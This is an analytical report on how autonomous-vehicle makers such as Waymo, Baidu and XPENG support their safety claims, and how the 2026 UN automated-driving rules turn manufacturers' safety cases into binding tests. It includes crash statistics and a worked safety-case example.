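It attaches measurable indicators to the hazards and sets acceptance criteria for them, the limits that the results must meet. A company could meet every limit and still miss a hazard for which it set no limit. Waymo therefore checks its set of criteria against a minimum list of dimensions, according to *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025), a description by outside researchers. Waymo also examines whether the arguments, indicators and targets are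 reasonable, in a "case credibility assessment".

*Building a credible case for safety*, by Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, explains how to build a safety case. It does not include a safety case for any particular version of Waymo's software, and an approval authority would need one.

### From candidate software to release

Waymo's collision-avoidance tests show how the process works. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), engineers choose and build specific scenarios for the area and conditions in which the cars will operate. They then run a candidate version of the software through every scenario in simulation. They score each run for collisions and serious injuries, add up the scores and compare the totals with the acceptance criteria.

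One of Waymo's benchmarks is an imaginary driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict", who is sober and watches the danger as it develops. This is a higher standard than the average human driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones.

Analysts compare the test results with those of Waymo's other methods and may recommend a smaller or more limited service. Waymo can approve the software for one part of a city and hold it back elsewhere.

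Waymo then holds a readiness review, in which it judges the risk that would remain in the new deployment. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) proposes twelve criteria for this review. Waymo says that together they help to show that the system meets its requirements, that it performs well in the intended place and use, that Waymo has reduced the known risks, and that monitoring is in place to catch new ones (quoted in CleanTechnica, *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy*, 2025). Waymo combines numerical results with qualitative judgement because it doesn't think any single measure is enough. Presumably a car with excellent simulation results could still fail the review if nobody had set up the monitoring.

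The safety case then provides what Waymo calls an independent analysis of whether this process is appropriate. "Independent" seems to mean separate from the release review, since Waymo builds the safety case itself. The values in the acceptance criteria are only predictions until the cars are in service. After release, the company checks whether the cars perform as well on the road as the approval assumed, and *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) commits it to act quickly on problems that emerge.

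Waymo's approach is much closer to something a regulator could use than Baidu's slide. Waymo (2025) notes that the industry has no agreed way to determine readiness, and hopes its approach will help guide regulation. But Waymo writes the criteria, applies them and makes the decision. To check a release, a regulator would need the numerical limits, the results for that version of the software, and a record of who approved it and with what reservations.

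*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro, 2026), the journal version of the paper, adds that the twelve criteria presuppose suitable safety management practices and various cultural, procedural and operational conditions. If an authority copied the criteria into a rule, a company without these practices and conditions could meet all twelve and still be dangerous.

### What the audience heard

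ITU's summary of the Centre Stage session contains hardly any of this. For Waymo, it lists the public's positive reaction, the launch in five cities, more than 50 million miles of driving and large reductions in injuries. It omits the safety case and the twelve criteria, which Waymo had published two months earlier. The summary is short, so Vanhoucke may have talked about them. Waymo's director of safety research, Trent Victor, discussed testing at another session of the ITU and UNECE symposium, according to AutoSens' *Exploring the Worldwide Status of Automated Vehicle Testing*.

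The summary leaves out Baidu's framework too, but it includes Baidu's figures. On Pan's slide the 170 million km are described as "real-world operations", while in ITU's text they are "public road testing". These could be quite different, because test cars often have a safety driver who can prevent a crash. Anyone who cites ITU for the figure is relying on Baidu's own number, and still can't tell how much of the distance was driverless.

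### Baidu's figures

Pan's slide on Baidu's record makes four claims: 170 million km of operations, no major accidents, one-fourteenth of the insurance claims of a "human benchmark", and a service ten times safer than human drivers. The slide cites no source and doesn't define the period, the human benchmark or a "major accident". Her slide on road deaths worldwide does cite sources, the World Health Organization and the US road-safety agency, NHTSA.

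These omissions matter. The claims might be counted per kilometre or per car, and a robotaxi covers far more kilometres in a year than a private car. The count might include every claim or only those in which Baidu's car was at fault. A company that runs its own fleet may also pay for small repairs itself, which keeps them out of the insurance records. "Ten times safer" could refer to crashes, injuries or deaths, and each would need very different evidence.

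An operator can give a more informative figure than Baidu's by stating the distance, the places and the baseline. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a study of liability claims over 25.3 million miles in four cities. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the study found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for the overall driving population. Compared with recent cars that have modern driver-assistance features, the reductions were still 86% and 90%. Baidu's one-fourteenth is a reduction of 93%, which is close enough to these results that it isn't absurd.

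### Waymo's crash data

Waymo's latest peer-reviewed comparison of its crash rates with human benchmarks appeared in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver, divides crashes into eleven types and counts them regardless of fault. Waymo reports 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, 82% fewer that injured motorcyclists and 96% fewer crashes with injuries at intersections.

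The size of the reduction in Waymo's crash rate depends on which crashes are counted. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that in an earlier study over 7.1 million miles, Waymo's rate was 80% lower for crashes with any reported injury but only 55% lower for crashes reported to the police. A company that publishes a single percentage can therefore choose the more favorable one.

Waymo has since used the same methods to extend the comparison to 271.3 million miles through June 2026. The expected number in the table is how many such crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

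| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |

The counts in the first three rows follow from Waymo's percentages and its estimates of the crashes avoided. The intervals are newly calculated from those counts using the Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare events, and treating the human rate as known exactly. This simplification is reasonable because human drivers cover billions of miles, so almost all the uncertainty comes from Waymo's small counts. Even at the end of each interval least favorable to Waymo, its cars had a far lower rate of these crashes than human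 drivers.

The intervals only account for chance, and the baseline could still be wrong. Waymo builds the baseline from police-reported crashes and annual mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out motorways. It gives more weight to the parts of a city where its cars drive most. This is much fairer than using a national average, but Waymo can't adjust for the time of day with the mileage data, and crash rates are generally higher late at night.

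For crashes with any reported injury, Waymo also raises the human rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. This favours Waymo, but removing the adjustment would only lower the reduction from 82% to about 74%, assuming Waymo makes it in the natural way, by dividing the reported rate by 0.68. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for serious-injury or airbag-deployment crashes. Those rates probably miss some human crashes too, and so understate Waymo's advantage.

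Comparisons between cities also need care. Waymo's injury crash rates were similar in San Francisco and Los Angeles, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles. These rates were 90% below the human benchmark in San Francisco and 65% below it in Los Angeles, mainly because the San Francisco benchmark was nearly three times as high as the one in Los Angeles. A regulator should therefore ask for the operator's crash rate and the human benchmark as well as the percentage.

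Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes and showed the smallest significant improvement of any crash type, with 88 cases against an expected 169. Regulators could usefully ask how often the Waymo car was the one in front, and whether it had braked unexpectedly.

Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, spent weeks on an earlier batch of the data and found 91% fewer serious crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025). His analysis is a useful check on the calculations, but it can't reveal errors in the data, which came from Waymo. Waymo (2026) quotes Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan's transport research institute, who thinks the consistency of the results across cities supports the conclusions.

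Outsiders can check Waymo's crash counts largely because a standing order from NHTSA requires operators of automated driving systems to report crashes, and Waymo publishes the report numbers behind its counts. But the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate comes from Waymo itself. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* covers every company that reports under the order, but it compares only the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage, so it can't show which company crashes most often. A regulator who wants comparable crash rates should require operators to report their mileage too.

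### How many miles without a death

Deaths are the outcome people care about most and the hardest to measure, because they are rare even with human drivers. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate at 1.13 deaths per 100 million miles in 2018 and 1.34 in 2022.

Suppose that a fleet has driven n miles without a death. If its true rate were r deaths per mile, the probability of such a clean record would be

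P = e^(−r × n)

To be 95% confident that the fleet's rate is no higher than r, this probability has to be 5% or less. Solving for n gives

n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

With the 2022 rate, n is about 224 million miles. With the 2018 rate it is about 265 million.

Baidu's 170 million km are about 106 million miles, less than half of what is needed. Even if the whole distance was driverless and nobody died, average American drivers would have about a one-in-four chance of matching that record. (Chinese roads may well have a different death rate, but Pan's slide doesn't give one.) Showing that a service is ten times safer in terms of deaths takes ten times as many miles, which is over 2.2 billion without a death, or about 21 times Baidu's total. So Baidu can't yet know that its service is "ten times safer" if the phrase refers to deaths. It may have plenty of evidence if the phrase refers to minor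 crashes, and it ought to publish that evidence.

Waymo's 271 million miles exceed both thresholds, but the formula assumes no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person died. Waymo's comparison has to count crashes regardless of fault because the human figures do, so this death counts even though it would be unfair to blame the robotaxi. With one death, the distance needed at the 2022 rate rises to about 354 million miles, and more deaths would raise it further.

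The national rate is also a poor baseline for Waymo. It includes motorways and country roads, where people drive fast, whereas Waymo's cars use only pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026). If the human death rate on those roads were half the national rate, Waymo would need twice as many miles without a death to support the same conclusion. The national rate also divides deaths by the miles driven by all vehicles, so when two cars crash, the miles of both are counted. A robotaxi company that counts every fatal crash involving its cars divides by only its own miles, which makes it look worse. These problems bias the comparison in opposite directions, and the national rate is unlikely to give a precise answer.

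Waymo has strong evidence that its cars are in fewer serious crashes, and it would be surprising if they didn't also reduce deaths. But the reduction in deaths is an inference from injuries, and the number of deaths alone can't yet confirm it.

The calculation also assumes that the driving software doesn't change. Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week in June 2026, so it would have to freeze its software for about 56 weeks to cover 224 million miles with one version, and the public would bear the risk of the test. An authority that has to decide before a release can't wait for these statistics. It needs the simulations, criteria and arguments in the safety case, and can later use the crash data to check whether they were sound.

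### Recalls and investigations

Reports of robotaxi incidents became more common partly because there were more robotaxis. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that autonomous vehicles in the United States had 9.4 incidents with injury or property damage per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025. Mileage grew about 3.3-fold, so the number of incidents still nearly doubled. The estimate is rough because it relies on industry mileage inferred from Waymo's public milestones and guesses about Waymo's market share.

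Individual incidents can reveal faults that don't show up in averages. In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 1,200 cars after low-speed collisions with gates and chains. A software recall is usually an update, and Waymo had already installed this one. The monitoring in its framework seems to have worked, but only after a number of collisions.

The school-bus cases are more worrying. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped to let children off. The school district in Austin reported a series of similar cases, and Waymo recalled the software in December. Crash counts don't include a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone, so Waymo's statistics could look excellent while its cars repeatedly did something that might kill a child. An authority should ask which of the twelve criteria Waymo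 expected to reveal this problem before release, and why a school district had to point it out.

In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA opened another investigation. Waymo said in its defence that the child had run out from behind a parked vehicle, and that its car had braked to under 6 mph, whereas a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Waymo makes the same kind of comparison before a release. The comparison may be right, but it depends on the speed and reaction time assumed for the hypothetical driver, so investigators need the model and its inputs. They should also ask whether a careful human would have been driving more slowly outside a school.

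In August 2025, within a month of Pan's talk, one of Baidu's Apollo Go cars fell into a construction pit in Chongqing while carrying a passenger. The passenger was apparently unhurt, so Baidu might not count it as a major accident. At least three items on Baidu's slide apply to the incident: driving competence, operational safety and the feedback loop. If Baidu had published a framework as detailed as Waymo's, outsiders could ask which check had failed, whether the car had missed the barriers or there were none, and what Baidu changed afterwards.

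## A road demonstration and a drafting request: XPENG and the industry associations before the UN drafting group

Baidu and Waymo spoke in Geneva to an audience that does not write vehicle rules, but in February 2026 the Chinese electric-car maker XPENG gave rides in its cars to members of the UN group drafting the automated driving rules. Two months earlier, the carmakers' association OICA and the suppliers' association CLEPA had asked the same group to "clarify" a statement about artificial intelligence in the draft. XPENG and the associations had access to the drafters, but there is no good evidence that the rides or the AI request changed the rules. An OICA paper on data storage apparently did change them.

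### Rides in Shanghai

The drafting group met in Shanghai from 9 to 13 February, its first in-person session in China. In a press release, XPENG (2026) reports that officials and experts from Canada, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States rode in the city and on motorways in cars using XNGP, the company's driver-assistance system. Five of the group's six co-chairs come from these places and the sixth from China, but XPENG doesn't say whether any of them took part in the rides.

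XPENG began taking part in a separate UN task force on driver assistance in 2023 and joined the drafting group's meetings in 2025. It says it was the only "emerging" Chinese carmaker to attend the whole Shanghai session and give demonstrations, but established Chinese carmakers may have done the same.

The release is the main source for all of this. The Driven's *Tesla rival Xpeng shows off its autonomous driving chops with real-world demo* repeats it without an account from any passenger. Judging by the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the group's wrap-up puts attendance at about 90 and doesn't mention the rides. None of the 26 papers that GlobalAutoRegs lists for the session names XPENG as its submitter. Four of them came from China, including a typo correction.

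According to XPENG, the passengers could observe how the system perceived its surroundings, made decisions and controlled the car. They also saw what the company calls its "integrated safety framework", which includes driver monitoring and the logic for how the car and driver interact. The only result XPENG reports is a "smooth driving experience". It does not give the route, the distance, the number of passengers or how often the driver had to take over.

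### What a passenger cannot see

Riding in a car that warns its driver will probably help someone write better rules about such warnings. But a ride is very weak evidence of safety, because even fairly bad systems rarely make serious mistakes.

If all 90 participants had ridden 20 km each in separate cars, the demonstration would have covered 1,800 km. Even if nothing went wrong, the same formula as for robotaxi deaths would show only, with 95% confidence, that the system makes a serious mistake less often than once every 600 km. Many private cars cover that distance in two or three weeks. The real total was presumably below 1,800 km, since passengers can share a car. A company that chooses the route can also avoid the junctions its system handles badly.

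The group was also drafting rules for driverless systems, whereas XNGP is driver assistance, which requires a human to watch the road and step in when necessary. If XNGP misses a cyclist, the driver is supposed to brake, but the same miss in a driverless car could cause a fatal crash. XPENG names few parts of its safety design, and one of them, driver monitoring, would not apply to a driverless car.

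XPENG openly called the product driver assistance throughout. The Driven still called it "autonomous driving" in its headline, which shows how easily the two are confused.

The demonstration may still have been relevant to the group's work. In December 2025 Germany and the United Kingdom had proposed letting an automated system fall back to assisted driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*, a list of papers from the rulemaking. If a car may do this, the quality of the assistance matters, as does the car's ability to tell whether the driver is paying attention. XPENG also told delegates about VLA 2.0, its next driving model, on which it plans to build a robotaxi. But VLA 2.0 was still to come, so a good ride with XNGP is little evidence of how the robotaxi will perform.

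Japan's co-chair told WP.29 in March that the draft rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). Delegates can't inspect the first three by riding in a car. Ten days after XPENG's release, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), whose members make most of the vehicles sold in the United States, warned that outside or witnessed testing may be unable to cover the full range of complex situations on real roads. The Alliance was arguing against burdensome testing requirements, but its point applies at least as well to a demonstration that a manufacturer organises for visitors.

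The delegates could have made the rides more informative by choosing the routes themselves and asking for a log of every takeover. XPENG doesn't say whether they did.

XPENG is unlikely to have had a large effect on the rules, because GRVA had already sent the draft to WP.29 in January. In Shanghai the group adopted amendments about data recorders and spent much of its time on the guidance document. Some passages remained in square brackets, which the UN uses to mark unsettled text, until the spring. XPENG might have influenced the guidance or made delegates more favourable to its technology, but nobody has published evidence of either.

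XPENG had a commercial interest in the outcome. In January a Chinese delegate told GRVA that China was preparing a national regulation based on the draft GTR, with more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In March, according to Gasgoo's *He Xiaopeng* (2026), XPENG's chairman, He Xiaopeng, cited the UN draft in a post calling 2026 a watershed for autonomous driving, and the company asked China's legislature to speed up rules for cars that need no human backup within their design conditions. So a carmaker can use a UN text at home even if it didn't help write it.

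### A "clarification" about artificial intelligence

OICA and CLEPA submitted a paper titled "Clarification of statement on use of artificial intelligence". GlobalAutoRegs dates its second revision, ADS-17-14/Rev.2, to 19 December 2025. The two revisions suggest that the group discussed the wording, although they could also have been editorial.

The entry does not give the original statement, the proposed wording or the associations' reasons. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2025) lists the paper among several related to the draft GTR, and gives the draft's status as "amended and approved". That status covers the whole draft, so it doesn't show whether GRVA accepted this request or what the adopted GTR says about AI.

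The AI statement probably belongs to the explanatory part of the GTR rather than to its requirements. The associations submitted a companion paper on the "statement on scope of GTR", and a GTR comes with a statement of technical rationale and justification. No car would pass or fail because of a statement in the explanatory part, but it could still matter when governments write the GTR into national law and decide whether AI needs additional requirements.

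The associations' earlier position suggests what they wanted. In May 2023 OICA presented its joint paper with CLEPA, *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023), to GRVA. OICA's expert said existing WP.29 regulations were still effective for AI as currently used in vehicles. An ITU expert praised the paper for highlighting good practice in developing, testing, freezing and deploying software. Freezing means the company stops training a network before the final tests, so that the cars on the road run the version it tested. The industry's argument is much weaker for a system that keeps learning after the sale than for frozen software.

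The American Automotive Policy Council (AAPC), which represents US carmakers, took a similar position when WP.29 discussed setting up a new group on AI. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the AAPC's representative, who was also a secretary of the drafting group, said the existing guidelines on automated driving already considered AI in development and virtual testing, and advised WP.29 to make sure the new group's work would be complementary. The December request may well have had the same purpose of avoiding any suggestion that AI in cars needs a separate layer of rules. This is a guess based on the industry's record, since the associations' reasons for the request are missing.

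Two invented sentences show how such a clarification could affect a dispute between a regulator and a manufacturer. Suppose the manufacturer retrains its neural network on new data from rainy cities. The regulator could cite "Systems that use AI may need additional requirements" to demand evidence about the new training data, such as the completeness and representativeness checks in OASISS. The manufacturer could cite "These requirements apply regardless of the technology used" to argue that its ordinary safety case is enough. Neither sentence would settle the dispute, but each would strengthen one side's case.

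The technology-neutral version has good reasons behind it. Pedestrians need the same protection whether or not a car uses a neural network, and rules written around today's networks could soon be out of date. But the evidence needed to show that a car is safe does depend on the technology. An inspector can't read the driving rules in an end-to-end network like Wayve's, so a general demand for "sufficient evidence" may leave the manufacturer to decide what is sufficient, which is the hardest question. The European Commission seems to have seen some need for special treatment, since in March 2025 it submitted a proposal on data storage for end-to-end systems.

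Governments disagree with one another, and at least one shares the industry's position. The argument continued after the June vote. In October 2026 the Netherlands submitted a paper to the UN group on AI in vehicles describing a technology-neutral system that avoids product-specific AI tests and the re-approval of model updates, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### The data-storage paper that made it into the text

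The AI request was one of five papers that OICA submitted, alone or with CLEPA, for the drafting group's December session in Tokyo. SAE International, the engineering standards body, submitted four, and governments and the European Commission's research centre submitted seven. Other papers for the session have no named submitter. Most of the titles from OICA and SAE use the word "clarify" or "clarification". A change described this way may fix an ambiguity, but it may also narrow a duty, so a regulator should compare the old wording with the new.

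In ADS-17-08, one of its papers, OICA asked the group to clarify how manufacturers must retain data from the validation of their simulations. A company that tests its driving software in simulation has to show that the simulation behaves like the real world. An investigator would want the data from that validation if a car later crashed in a situation the company had only simulated. Keeping less data is cheaper but makes such an investigation harder. The title doesn't reveal whether OICA wanted manufacturers to keep more data, keep less or simply know what to keep.

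GlobalAutoRegs reports that the second revision of this paper contained the agreed material that the group left out of the draft and that GRVA's experts restored in May 2026. This is the best evidence in the record that an industry paper affected the rules. The group may have changed the proposal before agreeing to it, so the restored material may not be in OICA's original wording.

OICA also helped to run the group. The six co-chairs all came from governments or the European Commission, but the four secretaries came from OICA, AAPC, SAE International and JASIC, a Japanese centre for vehicle standards. After the vote in June, the US delegate thanked AAPC, a trade association whose members will have to follow the rules, for its "leadership in the development of the regulations". Secretaries can influence a text in small ways, such as by deciding how to present competing proposals. However,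 the paper that went missing was OICA's own agreed paper, which suggests that OICA did not have tight control of the draft.

Outsiders can learn more about carmakers' reasons from an American consultation than from these UN records. In January 2026 NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) published the draft GTR and gave anyone 30 days to submit comments, all of which would appear online. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation replied that it backed the GTR but objected to many of its provisions. It complained that the rules on simulation extended to the qualifications of individual staff, and that the GTR could put confidential business information at risk. In December OICA had submitted papers on information about personnel and, with CLEPA, on confidentiality in incident reporting. The Alliance is a different organisation, so regulators can't assume OICA had the same reasons, but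 the letter gives them an argument they can answer. The consultation informed only the US position, and it came after most of the drafting.

### Animals as road users

The experts who restored OICA's missing content in May also considered a proposal from Sentient Futures to count animals as "other road users" by changing the definition in paragraph 2.21 of the draft. They noted that the draft already covered animals elsewhere, since a table in one annex describes animal behaviour as specifically as that of pedestrians and cyclists.

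Developers can use the table of behaviours to see what the car may encounter, but the definition determines whom every duty towards other road users protects. If the definition included all animals and a car had to avoid endangering any road user, it could have to brake for a pigeon and risk a rear-end collision. The experts' question about insects was therefore fair. Drafters could answer it by covering only large animals, which would protect passengers from a collision with a moose but leave smaller animals such as hedgehogs unprotected.

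The experts left the definition for the drafting group to discuss after the vote. Two later proposals, whose summaries name no submitter, would address the subject in the guidance document instead. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to clarify understanding of the term "other road user"* describes an interpretation that covers "sentient entities" such as children and animals, which can't be expected to follow traffic rules or respond predictably to a car's signals. The safety case would have to allow for their behaviour where relevant to the ODD. The other proposal adds animals to the examples of what a car may meet in driving situations and test scenarios, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*.

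This would be a smaller gain for animals. An approval authority could cite the guidance when asking how a car responds to a deer at night, but the guidance can't create a duty that the regulation lacks. The wording also leaves open whether it covers insects, because people disagree about whether insects are sentient.

The drafting group had already agreed to the content of OICA's paper, whereas Sentient Futures, the animal group, was asking GRVA to change a central definition a month before the vote. This explains the difference in treatment more simply than favouritism towards carmakers does. GRVA would probably have given the same answer to anyone who proposed changing a definition that late. But OICA could get its paper agreed in time partly because it had staff and members who followed the work for years, which few small organisations can afford.

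They can partly make up for it by finding an ally. In April 2025 the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, and the Netherlands jointly submitted an amendment to the draft. Sentient Futures will have another chance to do something similar, since WP.29 has extended the drafting group's mandate by three years. The group has asked for authority to amend both driving rules, with draft proposals due by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

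## The UN driving rules of June 2026: how a company's safety evidence becomes part of a binding test

On 24 June 2026 WP.29 adopted two rules on automated driving systems: Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, under the 1998 Agreement, and UN Regulation No. 185, under the 1958 Agreement. In countries that apply them, manufacturers must run a safety management system, write a safety case and report serious events. An authority can reject a manufacturer's evidence. But the rules set few numerical limits, so the manufacturer also proposes most of the criteria the authority uses to judge its system.

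The technical content of the two texts is nearly the same. The safety case is in paragraph 5.3 of the GTR and paragraph 7.3 of the Regulation, and the other main requirements are also numbered two higher in the Regulation. The Regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The law firm Covington explains in *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (Inside Global Tech, 2026) that both rules start at Level 3 automation, where the vehicle drives itself in certain conditions but a person must take over when asked.

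### What a system has to achieve

The central principle is that an automated driving system must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

"No unreasonable risk" allows some risk, but the manufacturer has to show that society would accept the risk that remains after all its precautions. If a child runs out from behind a parked van five metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h, the car covers the distance in about a third of a second, and neither a person nor a computer could stop it in time. The manufacturer still can't simply call the collision unavoidable, because a careful driver might have passed the van more slowly.

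The draft GTR relies on the safety case instead of a single "bright-line performance metric", according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). So the draft sets no figure for deaths or crashes per million kilometres to separate reasonable from unreasonable risk.

Some requirements in the January draft are more absolute. The system's driving "shall not cause collisions" (paragraph 4.1.2.1), and the system must obey traffic rules (paragraph 4.1.2.6). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that no driving system can guarantee it will never cause a collision, because sensors can be blocked, people are unpredictable and braking has physical limits. It wants regulators to apply the test of unreasonable risk here too. The objection is partly fair, but much depends on the meaning of "cause", since a robotaxi hit from behind at a red light has not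 caused the collision.

### The duties and who checks them

The table shows what each duty involves. A technical service is a testing organisation that an approval authority designates. The last column is based on how type approval works, so it applies to the UN Regulation. Under the GTR, the examiner and the consequences depend on national law.

| Duty, with GTR paragraph | What the company supplies | Who examines it | If it falls short |
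|---|---|---|---|
| Safety management system (5.1) | Its processes for managing risk, suppliers and changes over the system's life | Auditors from the authority or a technical service | No approval until the company corrects the processes |
| Credible tests (5.2) | Proof that its simulations, track tests and road tests give reliable results | The same bodies | The authority can disregard the results, which may leave claims without support |
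| Safety case (5.3) | A description of the system, its safety concept, and claims with arguments and evidence | An independent reviewer, then the authority | No approval, or approval for a narrower ODD |
| Confirmatory tests (6.3.3) | A vehicle and technical help | The authority or a technical service runs the tests | The company must explain the result or fix the system |
| Monitoring and reporting (Annex 4) | Reports on serious events, and periodic reports | The authority that granted approval | Corrective action and, in the worst case, withdrawal of approval |
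| Data recording (4.3.1, Annex 6) | A recorder in each vehicle | The authority, before approval | No approval for the vehicle type |

According to the Alliance, the safety management system's provisions on risk largely match ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, so a well-run company should already have most of them in place. Managing risk in the supply chain is harder. A carmaker may buy a camera from a supplier that buys the chip from another company, and the Alliance says manufacturers often lack information about suppliers that far down the chain.

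The rules examine simulation more closely than the other two kinds of test. Amendments from June require the manufacturer to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations, GlobalAutoRegs reports. This is one of the most useful provisions in the text because it makes a company write down what its simulator leaves out before an accident reveals it.

In the safety case, the company must also explain how the system responds to failures, for instance by switching to a backup sensor or withdrawing some automated functions. An independent reviewer has to assess the case, but the January draft didn't specify whether the reviewer may work for the manufacturer. The Alliance wants to let companies use their own staff from a separate department. This would be cheaper and protect trade secrets, but the reviewer would still depend on the company for a salary.

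Confirmatory tests let the authority check safety for itself, but each country decides whether to use them. The Alliance dislikes this uncertainty and suggests that auditing the manufacturer's own tests might be enough. A regulator should be reluctant to agree, because an audit can show that a company followed its test plan but won't reveal a hazard missing from the plan.

After deployment, the manufacturer has to report "significant" and "critical" occurrences. In the January draft, the criteria included an injury that needed medical attention and damage that required a tow truck. The Alliance points out that someone who gets a bandage at a pharmacy might count as injured, and that minor sensor damage can make an automated car undrivable. It prefers the thresholds in NHTSA's existing reporting order. These complaints about the details are sensible, but a regulator can ignore a trivial report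 much more easily than it can find an unreported accident.

The recorder stores safety-relevant data, and the June amendments require it to keep images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after. In *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), the suppliers' association CLEPA supports the rules but warns that mandatory storage of non-essential data would needlessly raise cloud costs.

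### One claim about heavy rain

Suppose a company wants approval for a robotaxi that drives at up to 50 km/h in cities (the numbers in this example are invented). The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) notes that the draft GTR requires a manufacturer to define the weather, lighting and traffic in which its system can operate safely. The company therefore includes rain of up to 10 mm an hour in its ODD and calls anything above 4 mm an hour "heavy".

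**Claim.** In heavy rain within the ODD, the system poses no unreasonable risk to people crossing the road.

**Argument.** The car always detects a person early enough to stop. If the rain exceeds 10 mm an hour, the car notices and falls back to what the rules call a "mitigated risk condition", such as a stop at the roadside. For a car travelling at speed v, with a reaction time t and a deceleration a, the stopping distance is

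d = v × t + v² / (2a)

At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 5 m/s² on a wet road, the stopping distance is 6.9 + 19.3 = 26.2 metres. The company says its sensors reliably detect a pedestrian at 30 metres in heavy rain, which leaves a margin of almost four metres.

**Evidence and coverage.** The company divides heavy rain into three bands and combines them with day or night, two speed ranges and four kinds of road user, which gives 48 combinations. It aims to run 300 simulated near-collisions without a failure in each combination, or 14,400 in all. Completing 300 runs without a failure shows with 95% confidence that the car fails in no more than 1% of such situations, by the same formula as for robotaxi deaths.

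Failing 1% of the time would be terrible if the situations were common. But if the car meets one only every 100,000 km in heavy rain, it fails once in 10 million km. The company therefore has to show both how often the situations occur and how the car handles them. The rules don't specify the 48 combinations or the 300 runs. According to Inside Global Tech, regulators audit the manufacturer's scenario analysis to make sure it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions.

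In the audit, the authority asks what the simulator leaves out. The company's document on the toolchain shows that the simulator models falling rain and drops on the lens, but not the spray behind a lorry. All 14,400 runs have this gap, so another 100,000 would not close it. The auditors should also ask who knew about the gap and why that person judged it acceptable, since this would show whether the safety management system works.

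In the confirmatory test, the authority tests the car on a track with sprinklers while a lorry drives in the next lane. The car now detects a dummy pedestrian only at 22 metres. It travels 6.9 metres before braking, and the remaining 15.1 metres are too short for it to stop, so it hits the dummy at about 23 km/h.

The UN rules set no pass mark for lorry spray, but the company has failed because it claimed that the car would always stop in time. Under the new rules, voluntary safety work gains legal force mainly in this way, when a company's own claim becomes the test. An authority should therefore be suspicious of vague claims. If the company had claimed only that the car "responds appropriately to rain", the same result would have been much harder to use.

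The company could exclude lorry routes from the ODD or make the car slow down in spray. At 40 km/h the car can stop in 17.9 metres, well within the 22 metres. The company then has to update the safety case and repeat the tests, including some that check whether the car can recognise spray.

**Report after an incident.** A year later one of the cars, driving at 38 km/h in rain of 8 mm an hour, hits a cyclist, who goes to hospital. Under the January draft's threshold for injuries, the manufacturer has to report the collision. The recorder's images cover roughly the last 74 metres before the collision, so investigators can compare when the cyclist became visible with when the car reacted.

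Suppose the cyclist fell five metres in front of the car. A paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* argues that collisions like this do not show that a system has failed to meet the requirements. But if the car did not detect the cyclist until the last moment because headlights were reflecting off the wet road, the claim about heavy rain is false in conditions that the company included in its ODD. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a proposal for the UN guidance would treat such a performance limitation as reportable if it creates an unreasonable risk.

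Under another proposal, the manufacturer would analyse every occurrence, though not every analysis would lead to corrective action (GlobalAutoRegs). That is reasonable for the cyclist who fell. For the cyclist the system missed, the company should correct the system in every car, and the authority should ask what else the safety case assumed about wet roads.

### What a company can reuse

A company with a framework like Waymo's has already done much of this work. Its hazard analysis and acceptance criteria can go into the safety case, and its release reviews are part of a safety management system. Its simulated collision tests also count as evidence if the authority finds the simulator credible.

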